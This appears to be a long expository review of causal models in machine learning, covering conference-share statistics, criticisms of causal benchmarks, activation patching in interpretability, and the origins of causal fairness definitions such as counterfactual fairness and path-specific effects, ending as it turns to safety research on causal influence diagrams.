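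In a simulation with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or do not see the whole state of their environment. It also showed that the agent needs to succeed at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

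Coping with a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing a new goal does. Suppose two features of the environment always change together, and one causes the other. An agent that knows how the pair develops over time can plan for any goal, even if it doesn't know which feature is the cause. It needs to know which is the cause only when someone intervenes on one of them. Richens, Abel and colleagues compare this to Pearl's hierarchy, which ranks questions rather than abilities.

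### Learned or built in?

Pearl expected people to program causal models into machines, and researchers in the 2021 programme looked for training methods and network designs that would encourage causal structure. Richens and Everitt's theorem, by contrast, applies to any sufficiently robust agent, whatever its design or training, and does not explain how the agent became robust. It concerns only the information in the agent's decisions, so an agent could satisfy it without storing anything like a graph or reasoning step by step about causes.

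The theorem therefore supports Pearl's claim that robust intelligence requires causal knowledge, but gives no reason to think that a person must supply it. It also does not guarantee that ordinary training will produce it. If the training data are compatible with both A → B and B → A, no learner can be sure of adapting when A or B changes. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden within the problem of adapting to new data.

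They also see a use for the theorem in fairness and safety research. Some definitions of fairness, deception and harm need a causal model of the situation, and critics doubt that anyone can obtain one. If a capable agent already contains such a model, researchers might be able to extract it. So far they have done this only in small simulations.

Other researchers still supply the causal structure themselves. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents each possible shift as an intervention on a causal model whose variables and arrows have already been specified. An agent can then estimate its state and the shift together, and can still use standard planning methods.

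*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models given a correct causal graph with models that learn from the same data without one. The graph made no difference to the models' errors in new conditions when they could observe everything, but it helped when they could observe only part of the environment or when the layout changed. With a limited number of interventions, the original problem of learning robust causal representations from low-level sensors was still "practically intractable" when the sensors' readings were correlated.

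## Did structural causal models become common background?

By the early 2020s, causality had a yearly workshop at NeurIPS and the support of several of machine learning's best-known researchers. Whether structural causal models had become common background depends on whether that means that there were many papers on causality, that most researchers could read a causal graph, or that people used causal models in their ordinary work. One of these can be true without the others. Most machine learning researchers know Bayes' rule, for example, but few write papers about it.

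| Possible meaning | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Many papers on causality | A large or rising share of papers at the main conferences |
| Most researchers can read a causal graph | Polls, required courses, or papers that use causal graphs without explaining them |
| Causal models in ordinary practice | Causal models in papers and products whose main subject is something else |

### How many papers?

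Nobody seems to have published a count of causal papers at NeurIPS by year. A crude substitute is to count titles containing the word "causal". ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2014* lists 411 papers, and four of them (1.0%) have the word in the title. This method misses papers that use a causal model for some other purpose, and papers that use other terms, such as one by Bareinboim and Pearl on "transportability" (when causal findings from one population apply to another). Pearl also co-wrote one of the four papers with "causal" in the title, and Ricardo Silva, who later helped to organise the 2016 workshop, co-wrote another.

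This gives a baseline for 2014, but without the same count for later years we can't tell whether the share grew. Impressions are a poor guide because the whole conference was growing. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts 679 accepted papers at NeurIPS in 2017, 2,334 in 2021 and 5,286 in 2025. If causal titles had stayed at 1%, there would have been about 7, 23 and 53 in those years, so someone who went every year would have seen far more causal papers even though their share had not changed.

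There is better data for ICLR, a large deep learning conference that makes all its submissions public, including rejected ones. González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, collected 24,445 submissions from 2017 to 2024 and sorted them into 45 classes using the submitters' keywords. The table below shows some of these classes. The last column gives the total number of times submitters used the keywords that define each class.

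| Class | Papers in the class | Uses of its keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1,266 | 1,906 |
| Large language models | 538 | 785 |
| Diffusion models | 443 | 516 |
| Out-of-distribution | 275 | 300 |
| Causality | 202 | 237 |
| Interpretability | 177 | 356 |
| Fairness | 133 | 182 |

The causality class contains 0.8% of all submissions. This probably understates causality's share, because González-Márquez and Kobak could label only 53.4% of the papers. Among labelled papers, the share is about 1.5%. The class covers the keywords "causal inference", "causality" and "causal discovery", so it leaves out papers that used only other terms, such as "counterfactual" or "treatment effect". Each paper also went into only one class, with rarer keywords taking priority, which is why interpretability has fewer papers than causality even though its keyword was used more often. The figures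 combine all eight years, so they don't show a trend.

A share of one or two per cent is respectable for a specialism. For comparison, Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword at five leading conferences up to 2022, and 3,720 in 2025, almost a fifth of that year's papers. Their five leading topics are language models, diffusion models, reinforcement learning, deep learning and graph neural networks. In *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) sorted the papers of seven conferences into nine fields, which include "Interpretability, Fairness & Applications" but not causality.

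The subject was at least distinct enough for software to detect. *Modeling Dynamic Topics in Chain-Free Fashion by Evolution-Tracking Contrastive Learning* (2024) lists some 50 topics that one program found in NeurIPS papers from 2017. The most typical words of one topic include "causal", "treatment", "discrimination" and "fair". This may reflect the work on causal fairness appearing at the time. But "treatment" is also a legal term in discrimination cases, and the program may have merged two small subjects that shared vocabulary.

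There is therefore good evidence that causality spread at NeurIPS, but nobody has measured how far. The available numbers are consistent with many people having heard of the subject and few having worked on it.

### Who can read a causal graph?

There seems to be no poll asking machine learning researchers whether they understand causal graphs. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf published a textbook in 2017, so anyone who wanted to learn could, but we can't infer from this how many people read it. Some indirect evidence comes from what authors thought they had to explain.

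Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) survey prediction, image generation, explanations, fairness and reinforcement learning in *Causal Machine Learning*, which is almost 200 pages long. They leave out most work on estimating treatment effects, which they treat as a separate trend. They describe a "surge of interest" in causal machine learning, yet they assume no knowledge of causality and begin by explaining what a graph is. They explain how a graph splits up a joint distribution by comparing it to image generators that produce one pixel at a time, which they evidently expect readers to know already. They also write that causal methods usually involve assumptions "unfamiliar to large parts of ML".

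This survey starts from the basics, but that is weak evidence because surveys often do. The remark about unfamiliar assumptions is more direct evidence, and the survey's authors, who include Silva, have no obvious reason to play down the field's success.

Later authors still explained the basics to audiences of experts. In the opening figure of his ICML position paper, *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism*, the statistician Joshua Loftus (2024) explained what an arrow and an intervention are. At the same conference a year later, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) explained Pearl's three levels in *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*. ICML authors do not normally explain what a neural network is, but these authors did not count on their readers knowing how to use a causal graph, even though many researchers had probably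 seen one by then.

### Was machine learning biased against causal models?

Ordinary use of causal methods is harder to measure than the number of papers about them, because it requires looking inside papers on other subjects. *Causal Claims in Economics* (2025) offers a possible method. It breaks economics papers into claims and estimates what share of each paper's claims rest on causal methods. The average share was 7.7% in 1990 and 8.6% in 2000, and it kept rising. Nobody seems to have done this for machine learning, so the evidence is mostly testimony from people who want causal methods to spread and are disappointed with the results.

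Loftus, who helped devise counterfactual fairness, writes that the progress of causal methods has "stalled". He blames two opposite attitudes. Some scientists insist on using only correct models, even though no causal model is certain to be correct, while computer scientists prefer algorithms that need few or no assumptions.

His argument starts from the fact that a causal model includes all the claims of some predictive model and adds more. X may predict Y well without causing it, like gene B in the earlier example. A researcher can publish the predictor without saying whether X is a cause, but publishing a causal model requires taking a position on that, which a critic can attack.

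Loftus thinks this leads to a double standard. Researchers often want to know what to change, but present a predictive model and leave readers to draw the causal conclusion. He cites a study of observational research in four leading medical journals in 2010. Of the papers, 56% recommended a medical practice, and only 14% of those called for a randomised trial to confirm it. He thinks stating the causal assumptions is more honest, and also better for science because an explicit claim can be shown to be wrong. If an experiment changes X and Y stays the same, the result refutes a model in which X causes Y, but not one that only predicts Y from X.

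He gives two reasons why machine learning in particular might resist causal models:

- A general-purpose algorithm is easier to sell and to apply on a large scale, while a causal model needs knowledge of each new problem, such as which way the arrows point.
- The field advances through competitions on fixed tasks, usually scored by predictive accuracy. Requiring a model to be causal restricts the choice of models, so it is likely to reduce the score.

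Under the heading "Speculation", Loftus also suggests that reviewers may look for anything they can criticise because conferences reject most papers, and that the extra assumptions of a causal model are an easy target. He calls his whole argument about bias in machine learning "more speculative" than the rest and says he has no evidence to cite for it. The figures he cites come from medicine and health research.

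The ICLR data provide some evidence on the suggestion about reviewers. González-Márquez and Kobak compared acceptance decisions and average scores across subfields and found no systematic differences. This counts against a large bias, but they did not test causality separately. With about 200 causal papers and an average acceptance rate of 31%, chance alone could move the rate for causal papers by six percentage points in either direction, so a modest bias would be easy to miss. Bias could also reduce the number of submissions, if researchers expect unfavorable reviews and choose other projects.

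A simpler explanation is that some causal methods were tested fairly and did not help. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, had no general advantage over ordinary training in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison. Loftus could object that predictive accuracy is the wrong standard for a causal model. That is a good defence of models meant to guide actions, but not of invariant risk minimisation, which was meant to improve prediction.

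### Weak tests

Poinsot and colleagues agree with Loftus that causal methods have not been widely adopted, and that attitudes need to change. But they put much of the blame on how causal researchers test their own work. Researchers can test a predictor by hiding some of the answers and checking how many it gets right. They can't do this for the effect of a treatment on one person, because nobody observes both potential outcomes. Randomised trials can reveal average effects, but they are expensive and sometimes unethical. Researchers therefore rely on synthetic data, which they generate from a model they wrote themselves so that they know the true answer.

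The people who design these tests usually want their own method to perform best. They often use very simple equations and data that satisfy every assumption the method needs. Even small design choices can affect the results. Poinsot and colleagues describe an earlier study that changed how outcomes were simulated in IHDP, a standard benchmark, but kept the same data about people's characteristics, and the ranking of the methods changed considerably.

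They also ran their own test of RealCause, a popular program that learns from an existing dataset and generates realistic new data with a known treatment effect. The original developers reported that on IHDP its error was 0.17, when the true effect was 4.02. Poinsot and colleagues reproduced that number and then varied two things that should not have mattered much:

- They repeated the run on the same version of the data with 20 different random starting values. The average error rose to 0.38, and the largest was 1.77.
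- They kept one starting value and tried 100 versions of the benchmark. The average error was 0.95, and the largest was 9.45.

In one version, the true effect was −0.604, but the error averaged about 6.2 over the 20 starting values, ten times the size of the effect. The causal method that ranked best in one run could be among the worst in another.

This is good evidence that one widely used test is unreliable, but it does not establish that unreliable tests are the reason for low adoption. Poinsot and colleagues claim only that better tests are necessary, not that they are sufficient. Someone who wants to use a causal method in a hospital would still have to decide whether its assumptions hold there, which synthetic data cannot show.

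Poinsot and colleagues call the assumptions of causal methods "often unfalsifiable", whereas Loftus praises causal models for being easier to falsify. Both can be right, because they have different assumptions in mind. Experiments can refute the claim that X affects Y, but none can check how one patient's outcomes with and without treatment are related. Loftus's point is also difficult to apply in practice, because causal models are most useful where experiments are impossible, and in those cases nobody can run the test that would refute them.

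### A philosophical objection

Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2026), in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, think the trouble lies in the word "cause". After looking at how scientists in different fields use it, they conclude that a cause is usually part of a story about a mechanism. In physics and engineering, equations can describe the mechanism completely. Outside influences and processes at many scales make this much harder in biology, and they think no single statistical result can establish a cause in the social sciences. They would accept a causal claim in such fields only if different kinds of evidence agreed.

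They object to treating a graph that fits the independences in a dataset as proof of causation. They found no paper on real data in which a causal graph passed every test of the independences it implied. They also argue that most real systems have hidden common causes, which many methods assume do not exist.

The failed tests are less damaging than they sound, because even a correct graph would usually fail at least one test when many are run. Suppose a correct graph implies 20 independences, and a researcher tests each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the tests are unrelated, the chance that all 20 pass is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 tests, it is below 1%.

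Hidden causes are a more serious problem, and Pearl's followers do not deny it. The objection is strongest against causal discovery, in which a program infers the graph from data. It is weaker against someone who draws a graph from medical knowledge and uses it to choose what to adjust for, as in the hospital example. There, doctors supply the mechanism, which is close to what Kungurtsev and colleagues recommend. They regard causal methods as powerful statistical tools whose results people overstate.

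They also call causal learning "a major theme" of recent research and say that institutions have accepted it for important decisions in medicine and public policy, while Poinsot and colleagues think machine learning researchers underuse it. The critics have reason to stress the field's importance, and Poinsot and colleagues, who want wider adoption, have reason to stress how little it is used. Both descriptions could also be accurate, since a subject can be prominent in research but rare in everyday work.

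### A specialism with its own conference

In 2022, causality researchers held the first conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning (CLeaR), and Schölkopf co-edited its proceedings. The new conference and the low share of causality papers at ICLR suggest that causality became a specialism. Specialists could now publish for readers who did not need do(x) explained, while most other researchers continued to work without causal inference.

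By itself, however, a separate conference is weak evidence that structural causal models remained a specialism. Reinforcement learning also got its own conference in 2024, when it was among the leading topics at the general conferences. Causal researchers also kept publishing at the general conferences, including papers at ICML by Loftus and by Poinsot and colleagues. The stronger evidence is that authors still had to explain the basics there.

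### Interventions inside neural networks

Interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks produce their answers, is the best counterexample. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) reports that "interpretability" entered the 20 most common keywords at ICLR in 2024. Many researchers in this area now routinely intervene on networks.

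A trained network is a program that calculates a series of internal numbers, called activations, each from earlier ones. It is in effect an SCM whose equations are all known. It has no hidden confounders, and a researcher can set any activation to any value and rerun the rest of the program.

In a common technique called activation patching, a researcher runs a language model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". She saves some activations from the second run and inserts them into the first. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those activations carry information that determines the answer. A correlation between the activations and the city would not establish this, because the model might contain the information without using it.

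Causal abstraction goes further by using SCMs explicitly. A researcher writes down a simple causal model of what the network might be doing and checks whether interventions on the network have the effects the model predicts. Thomas Icard, who also worked on the second version of the hierarchy theorem, helped develop this method.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that it first calculates S = a + b, stores S in a certain group of activations, and then adds c. The test has three steps:

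1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, which gives 15, and save the group of activations that is supposed to hold S. Under the hypothesis, its value is 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but insert the saved activations. The simple model predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

If the network outputs 12, and passes the same test for many other inputs, the simple model describes both what the network outputs and how it works. A network that added b and c first would also give the right sums in ordinary use, but it would generally fail this test because none of its activations would hold a + b.

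This is a real use of causal models in work mainly about something else, and it avoids the problem that Poinsot and colleagues describe. A researcher can test a counterfactual about a network by running the network on the same input with and without an intervention and observing both outcomes, which is not possible with a patient.

Interpretability researchers need only a small part of the theory because experiments on a network are easy to run. Back-door paths, the adjustment formula and the do-calculus are mostly for inferring causal effects without an experiment. Activation patching doesn't even need a causal graph, just as biologists can switch off a gene to see what happens without drawing one. Its popularity shows that machine learning researchers are comfortable with interventions, but not that they know how to use a structural causal model to draw conclusions from observational data.

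## Where did fairness researchers get their causal models?

The researchers who brought causal models into the study of fairness took them mostly from Judea Pearl's books and papers, and several had worked with Pearl or belonged to Schölkopf's group. Fairness researchers ask counterfactual questions about people, such as whether a bank would have lent to an applicant if she had been of another race. They need a causal model to estimate the answer because they can't rerun a person's life as they could rerun a neural network.

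Until 2017, most definitions of fairness in machine learning were statistical. Demographic parity requires a program to give favourable predictions to the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires equal rates only among people with the same true outcome, such as those who would repay a loan. Calibration requires a prediction to be right equally often in every group. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts how these definitions came into conflict over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether an offender will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called the score discriminatory because it violated equalised odds. Northpointe, its developer, replied that the score was calibrated. Researchers then showed that no score can satisfy both requirements, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

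### Causal ideas before 2017

Data-mining researchers had already used graphs to look for discrimination. In *Combating discrimination using Bayesian networks*, Mancuhan and Clifton (2014) modelled past decisions with the kind of network that Pearl developed in the 1980s, and measured how a protected attribute affected the result. In lecture slides, Clifton (2017) described the aim as a classifier that reduces unequal outcomes even when it does not know a new applicant's group. But the arrows in a Bayesian network need only describe a probability distribution, so a network can fit the data without showing what causes what.

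*Wrong side of the tracks* (2014), by Simon DeDeo, was closer to law and ethics. DeDeo warned against basing public decisions on algorithms that give no account of causes, and cited Michael Moore and Antony Honoré on causation in the law.

### Counterfactual fairness

In March 2017, Kusner, Loftus and two colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London proposed a definition of fairness based on counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, they call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group.

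Formally, take an SCM with a protected attribute A, other observed variables X and background factors U. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y, all values x and a, and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. Both sides describe the same person, whose attribute is in fact a. The left side is the probability of the prediction y as things are, and the right side is its probability had the attribute been a′. Calculating the right side takes the usual three steps of abduction, action and prediction.

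Kusner and colleagues took their definition of a causal model from Pearl's 2000 book, and the three steps of the calculation from a 2016 primer by Pearl, Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell. The primer already had an example about discrimination. It considers a decision y that someone has already made, and asks how likely it is that the decision would have differed had the person's attribute been different:

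P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) ≠ y | X = x, A = a, Ŷ = y)

Kusner and colleagues removed the decision from the evidence. Knowing the decision helps someone investigate an employer's past conduct, but someone designing a new predictor doesn't have a decision yet.

Silva, one of the four, had worked on causality for years. He did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, a centre of research on inferring causal graphs, and helped organise the 2016 NeurIPS workshop.

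### The red car

The best-known example in the paper is about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. People of one race like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive. Let A be 1 for that race and 0 for everyone else. Let U be a driver's aggressiveness, X the liking for red cars and Y the accident risk:

X := A + U,  Y := U

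Suppose that half of all drivers have A = 1, and that U is independent of A, with mean 0 and variance 1. The insurer observes A and X but not U.

An insurer trying to be fair might ignore race and predict risk from X alone. The best line has a slope of 0.8, which is the covariance of X and Y (1) divided by the variance of X (1.25), and the prediction is 0.8 × (X − 0.5). For a driver with A = 1 and U = 0.5, X is 1.5 and the predicted risk is 0.8. If the same driver had been of another race, X would have been 0.5 and the predicted risk 0. The true risk is 0.5 in both cases. Changing A moves the prediction by 0.8 no matter how aggressive the driver is.

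If the insurer uses both variables, the best prediction is X − A, which equals U and is 0.5 for this driver regardless of race. A fair predictor may therefore need a person's race as an input to cancel the influence of race on other variables.

Including race is not always enough. Kusner and colleagues also consider a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Because of segregation, race affects where people live, and police make more arrests in the areas they patrol most. With the numbers above, let X now be the neighbourhood and let Y := U + X. The best prediction from A and X is 2X − A, which equals 2U + A, so it moves by 1 when A changes. The remedy is to work out U and predict from U alone.

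### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from earlier grades, entrance exam scores, race and sex. A predictor is always counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attributes do not affect, directly or indirectly. But the researchers believed that race and sex had affected every grade and score, so they had to construct suitable inputs:

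- "Fair K" assumes that each student has a hidden level of knowledge, independent of race and sex, which affects all the grades and scores. It estimates this level and predicts from it.
- "Fair Add" uses race and sex to predict a student's earlier grades and exam score, subtracts those predictions from the real values, and uses what remains.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, exam score, race and sex | 0.873 |
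| Unaware | Grades and exam score | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Grades and exam score, minus the part that race and sex predict | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The two fair predictors had errors about 5% and 6% higher than the full predictor. This doesn't necessarily make them worse, because the researchers considered the first-year grades used to measure error to be biased.

Kusner and colleagues also generated simulated students from the knowledge model, changed their race or sex, and ran the two ordinary predictors again. The predictions shifted when race changed but hardly moved when sex changed, because sex had little effect on grades and scores in the model. The test assumes the knowledge model is right, so it can't be used to check the model. Kusner and colleagues replied that researchers usually assess causal methods on simulated data, but admitted that no data could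 fully confirm the model's equations. Poinsot and colleagues later criticised this reliance on simulated data.

### The paper from Tübingen

Three months later, Schölkopf and Janzing entered the field with *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017), written with four co-authors. One of them, Moritz Hardt, had helped to devise equalised odds. The paper started from a puzzle in his earlier work. He and two colleagues had described two scenarios that seem morally different but produce identical data, so no statistical definition of fairness can tell them apart.

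Kilbertus and colleagues used causal graphs to distinguish two scenarios whose best predictors output the same numbers. In one, group membership affects a qualification, which affects the outcome, and the best predictor uses the qualification. In the other, group membership affects the outcome directly, and the best predictor uses group membership itself. If the qualification is legitimate, only the second predictor discriminates. The researchers credit Pearl's causal explanation of Simpson's paradox as their inspiration, and Kilbertus gave the same account in a doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021).

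They proposed two criteria. A sceptic would object to every causal path from the protected attribute to the decision unless it passes through a "resolving" variable, whose influence people accept as fair. Their example is the choice of department in a dispute over admissions at Berkeley. Someone with a more benevolent view would accept every path unless it passes through a "proxy", such as a name or the language spoken at home. For a predictor R and a proxy P, the benevolent criterion is

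P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

Suppose speaking another language at home lowers an applicant's test score by ten points. A predictor that adds ten points to these applicants' scores can still use the test, but the language no longer affects its prediction.

This criterion is about interventions, so it needs weaker assumptions than counterfactual fairness, but it also protects individuals less. Loftus and colleagues describe a rule that favours one race for half of the population and the other race for the other half. Every person would have received the opposite decision had their race been different. But the average effect is zero, as with the treatment that saves half of the patients and kills the other half, so an interventional test on race would not detect the unfairness.

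### Path-specific effects

Two of Pearl's former doctoral students, Ilya Shpitser and Elias Bareinboim, brought another part of his work into fairness research. In May 2017, Nabi and Shpitser's *Fair Inference on Outcomes* defined discrimination as an effect that travels along forbidden paths of a causal graph.

They first show why a statistical measure can miss discrimination. Some American states forbid employers to discriminate against people with past convictions. In an invented example, 99% of men and 1% of women have a conviction, and employers hire at these rates:

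| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| With a conviction | 6% | 1% |
| Without a conviction | 20% | 5% |

There are equal numbers of men and women. Employers hire 6.0% of people with convictions and 5.2% of people without, but these rates can hide discrimination against people with convictions because gender is a confounder. The adjustment formula gives a hiring rate of 3.5% if everyone had a conviction and 12.5% if nobody had one.

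In other cases, only part of a cause's effect is objectionable. Let A be gender, M an applicant's qualifications and Y the hiring decision. The direct effect of changing gender from a′ to a is

E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]

Here Y(a, M(a′)) is the decision if gender were a but the qualifications were what they would have been under a′. Nabi and Shpitser compare this to a nicotine patch, which gives people nicotine without the smoke. They also quote a 1996 court ruling, which Pearl had cited, in which the question is what the employer would have done had the employee been of another race "and everything else had been the same".

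A path-specific effect extends this to any set of paths. Each variable on a chosen path responds as if A were a, and everything else responds as if A were a′. For a construction job, Nabi and Shpitser would allow gender to affect hiring through a test of strength, but not directly or through the applicant's number of children. A person has to decide which paths are unfair for each job.

Their method finds the model that best fits the data while keeping the unfair effect within set limits. They tried it on two datasets:

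- With records of defendants from Florida, they predicted reoffending and treated only the direct path from race as unfair. In an ordinary model, changing a defendant's race from white to black multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3 along this path. Limiting the factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Simply leaving out race reduced it to 64.0%.
- With a standard dataset on income, they blocked the direct path from gender and the paths through marital status. Accuracy fell from 82% to 72%.

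The second result is doubtful. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) finds that the experiment does not meet the conditions that would guarantee the data can reveal these effects.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, divided the total gap between two groups into direct, indirect and "spurious" parts. The spurious part comes from common causes of the protected attribute and the decision. In one simulation, the total gap was 0.352. Removing direct discrimination would reduce it to 0.277, removing indirect discrimination to 0.306, and removing the spurious part to 0.121.

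Zhang and Bareinboim trace the idea of dividing up an effect to Sewall Wright's path analysis in the 1920s. Social scientists took it up in the 1960s, mostly with linear equations, and Pearl extended it to arbitrary equations in 2001. They also cite Mancuhan and Clifton's paper, and Clifton taught at Zhang and Bareinboim's university, Purdue.

Zhang and Bareinboim disagree with Kusner's group about the spurious part of a disparity. If a company hires only people with higher education, in a society where education makes people less religious, it will hire few believers. Zhang and Bareinboim count this as a form of discrimination that education may justify. Loftus, Kusner and colleagues do not consider it unfair to believers, because religion has no effect on the decision. They argue that if it is unfair, education should itself be a protected attribute.

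Zhang and Bareinboim link these distinctions to the law, as does *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), by Plečko and Bareinboim. In their account, the doctrine of disparate treatment prohibits using a protected attribute in a decision. That would rule out the fair predictor in the red-car example, which has to use the driver's race.

### Changing a person along some paths only

In February 2018, Chiappa and Gillam, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, combined counterfactual fairness with path-specific effects. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), they call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the protected attribute been different only along the unfair paths. This definition suits medicine, for example, because some diseases occur mainly in one sex (*SPARC*, 2024).

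Their method can be shown with a made-up construction firm. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, M the number of years an applicant has been out of work, L the result of a strength test, and Y the score that the firm has given such applicants in the past:

M := 2A + ε_M,  L := −3A + ε_L,  Y := −A − M + L

The ε terms are background factors with mean 0. Suppose the direct path from A to Y and the path through M are unfair, while the path through L is fair. In a linear model, the effect along each path is the product of its coefficients. Adding the effects along the unfair paths gives −1 + 2 × (−1) = −3.

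A woman with M = 3 and L = 5 would score −1 − 3 + 5 = 1. Since M = 3, her ε_M must be 1. Chiappa and Gillam's method removes the direct penalty and recalculates M without the effect of gender, which gives 1, but leaves the strength test unchanged. Her corrected score is −1 + 5 = 4.

Nabi and Shpitser's method would average over M instead of using her own value, and so would discard the fact that she has been out of work a year longer than the average woman. Chiappa and Gillam's correction keeps that information, and they use deep learning to do the same when the equations are not linear.

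*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out that the definition becomes counterfactual fairness if all paths from the attribute to the decision count as unfair. *PC-Fairness* (2019) gives one formula that covers several earlier causal definitions as special cases.

### How separate were the first papers?

| First version | Work | Main source of its causal model |
|---|---|---|
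| February 2014 | Mancuhan and Clifton | Bayesian networks |
| March 2017 | Kusner and colleagues | Pearl's 2000 book and 2016 primer |
| May 2017 | Nabi and Shpitser | Pearl's and Shpitser's work on path-specific effects |
| June 2017 | Kilbertus and colleagues | Pearl's account of Simpson's paradox |
| November 2017 | Zhang and Bareinboim | Pearl's SCMs and his work on direct and indirect effects |
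| February 2018 | Chiappa and Gillam | Pearl's books and the 2017 papers |

Kusner and colleagues write that Kilbertus's group introduced its approach "independently". This is plausible because the papers appeared three months apart, which is a short time to start and finish such a project. Kilbertus and colleagues also say they worked independently of several other papers, including Nabi and Shpitser's, but it is not clear whether they mean to include Kusner's, which they discuss separately.

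The two groups did have some links, however. Fair Add relies on a type of model that Peters, Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf had studied. Kusner and colleagues also thank Adrian Weller, a researcher at Cambridge, where Kilbertus and Rojas-Carulla were also based. These links show only that news could have travelled between the groups.

Reference lists are imperfect evidence because authors revise their papers. The published version of Kusner's paper cites work from May and June 2017, which the authors could not have read before they posted the first version in March.

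Zhang, Wu and Wu posted a causal framework for finding and removing discrimination in November 2016, so Kusner and colleagues overstated their claim when they later called their own work "the first explicitly causal approach to address fairness". Nabi and Shpitser describe Zhang, Wu and Wu's work as the closest to their own. Chiappa and Gillam list nine earlier papers on causal fairness and add that Pearl had already treated unfairness as a causal effect in his books.

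### Can race be a cause?

Nobody can assign a person a race the way a doctor can assign a patient a drug. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu argue that the problem is more than practical. In their view, social facts such as where people live and how they are treated are part of what it means to belong to a race in a given society, rather than effects of race as a separate property. If so, an arrow from race to neighbourhood in a causal model is a mistake, because one can't change a person's race and then ask what happens to the things that partly make it up.

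Kilbertus and colleagues accept some of this. They call interventions on race or gender "notoriously difficult to conceptualize", which is one reason they intervene on proxies such as names.

Kusner and colleagues reply that "race" is shorthand for many specific things, and that one could imagine changing each of them, even if nobody could change them all at once. In some experiments, researchers send employers identical résumés with different names, which changes the race that the employer perceives. Kusner and colleagues also cite a 2014 commentary, *Race and sex are causes*, by Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour, who co-wrote the primer with Pearl. Loftus and colleagues add that the counterfactual can compare two hypothetical people who have the same background factors but differ in race, so it need not involve changing anybody.

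The résumé experiments are a good answer when the question is whether an employer treats applicants differently because of their perceived race, but counterfactual fairness usually requires more. In the law school example, the model has to specify how race affected a student's own grades over many years, and changing the name on an application can't show this. Comparing two hypothetical people also assumes that something, such as "knowledge", is independent of race and means the same in both groups, which Kohler-Hausmann and Hu would dispute. Their objection is therefore much stronger against counterfactual fairness than against measures of direct discrimination.

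*Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) makes a separate criticism, that a decision can be fair without being counterfactually fair.

### Is it just demographic parity?

Researchers also disagree about whether the causal model is needed at all. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022), published at a conference in 2023, argues that the causal definition of fairness is nearly equivalent to demographic parity, a much simpler statistical definition. Silva replied in 2024 that the equivalence does not hold.

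Kusner and colleagues had already proved in 2017 that the causal definition sometimes implies the statistical one. A predictor satisfies demographic parity if the background factors can be calculated exactly from the observed data and the predictor uses only those factors, plus any variables that are independent of the protected attribute given those factors. The fair predictor in the red-car example satisfies demographic parity because U has the same distribution in both groups.

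But neither definition implies the other in general. The company that hires only educated people is counterfactually fair to believers, since changing their religion would not change their education, yet it hires a smaller share of believers than of non-believers. Kusner and colleagues could answer that the causes of a protected attribute should normally be protected too, which would make the company's rule unfair. That answer does not help with the rule that favours one race for half of the population and the other race for the rest. This rule satisfies demographic parity because both races receive the same share of favourable decisions, but it violates counterfactual fairness for everyone.

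## Where did safety researchers get their causal models?

Like fairness researchers, safety researchers took their causal tools from Pearl's books, but some were using these tools years before anyone proposed counterfactual fairness. They first applied the tools to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In 2019, a group at DeepMind combined Pearl's graphs with influence diagrams, which decision analysts had developed to help people make decisions. The result was the causal influence diagram (CID), a causal graph with added nodes for an agent's decisions and for the utility it maximises.

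### Newcomb's problem in Pearl's notation

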